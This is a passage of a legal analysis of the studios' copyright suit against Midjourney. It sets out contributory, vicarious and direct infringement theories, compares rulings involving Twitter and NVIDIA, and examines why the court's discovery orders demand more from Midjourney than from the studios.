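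A photographer's claim against Twitter survived in the Los Angeles court that is hearing the Midjourney case. The photographer said Twitter had ignored more than 100 notices about particular pictures. The studios can point to Disney's unanswered letter, but a general complaint about copying gives a company less to act on than a notice about one picture. Warner Bros. alleges that Midjourney removed the video block and presented the change to subscribers as an improvement. That allegation is stronger, because promoting the change is closer to encouraging copying than ignoring a letter is.

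The studios would struggle to copy an argument that authors made against the chipmaker NVIDIA. The authors said NVIDIA gave customers scripts whose only purpose was to download and prepare a dataset that included pirated books. The judge let the claim continue because it concerned those scripts and not NVIDIA's whole software toolkit. By contrast, the Midjourney features that animate Batman also animate a subscriber's own drawings.

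The motion was still pending in mid-October 2026. If Midjourney wins, the studios will lose one way of holding it responsible for subscribers' pictures, but not the others. The studios replied that the motion does not address vicarious infringement, which is separate from contributory infringement and does not depend on intent. Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style, LLC et al. v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al* (2026) describes a court drawing the same distinction after *Cox*.

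| Claim about the pictures | What the studios must show | What subscribers' jobs can add |
|---|---|---|
| Direct infringement | Midjourney itself copied, displayed or distributed their characters | The pictures, and whether Midjourney published them |
| Vicarious infringement | Subscribers infringed, and Midjourney could control this and profited from it | The pictures, Midjourney's moderation decisions and the subscribers' plans |
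| Contributory infringement | Subscribers infringed, and Midjourney intended them to | The pictures, but little about intent |

A million pictures of Darth Vader would be strong evidence of what subscribers did, but Midjourney's advertising, internal messages and instructions to users would be better evidence of whether it encouraged them. The jobs would therefore keep most of their value as evidence without the contributory claim, and would still bear on market harm.

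### Why Midjourney has to disclose more than the studios

Midjourney must copy its training datasets in full and swear that nothing is missing, while the studios need only produce documents "sufficient to show" how they trained consumer-facing AI that features the asserted works.

Midjourney must hand over its data mainly because that data records the conduct the studios are suing over. In their joint planning report with Midjourney, Disney and Universal described both Midjourney's training and its outputs as direct infringement, and they need Midjourney's records to prove either. None of their claims depends on how they train AI themselves, so their own records are relevant to a defence at most.

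That reason is sound but incomplete, because a defence can also justify discovery, and fair use may decide this case. It matters more whose conduct the records describe. The ChatGPT logs show what the defendant's product does, while a studio's AI records are usually only indirect evidence about the defendant's copying.

Midjourney can search one database with a program, while the studios might have to question staff in dozens of departments.

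None of this explains why the studios' disclosures should be harder to check than Midjourney's. Midjourney has to certify its samples and list every eligible job, but the studios choose which documents are sufficient. Each studio could make its disclosures easier to check, without revealing any internal tool, by providing a sworn list of its consumer-facing models and their data sources.

The September order also weakens the objection that a studio's datasets and model weights are too sensitive to give a competitor, because the same restricted access could protect them. Midjourney would still have to show that those records are relevant enough to justify the search.
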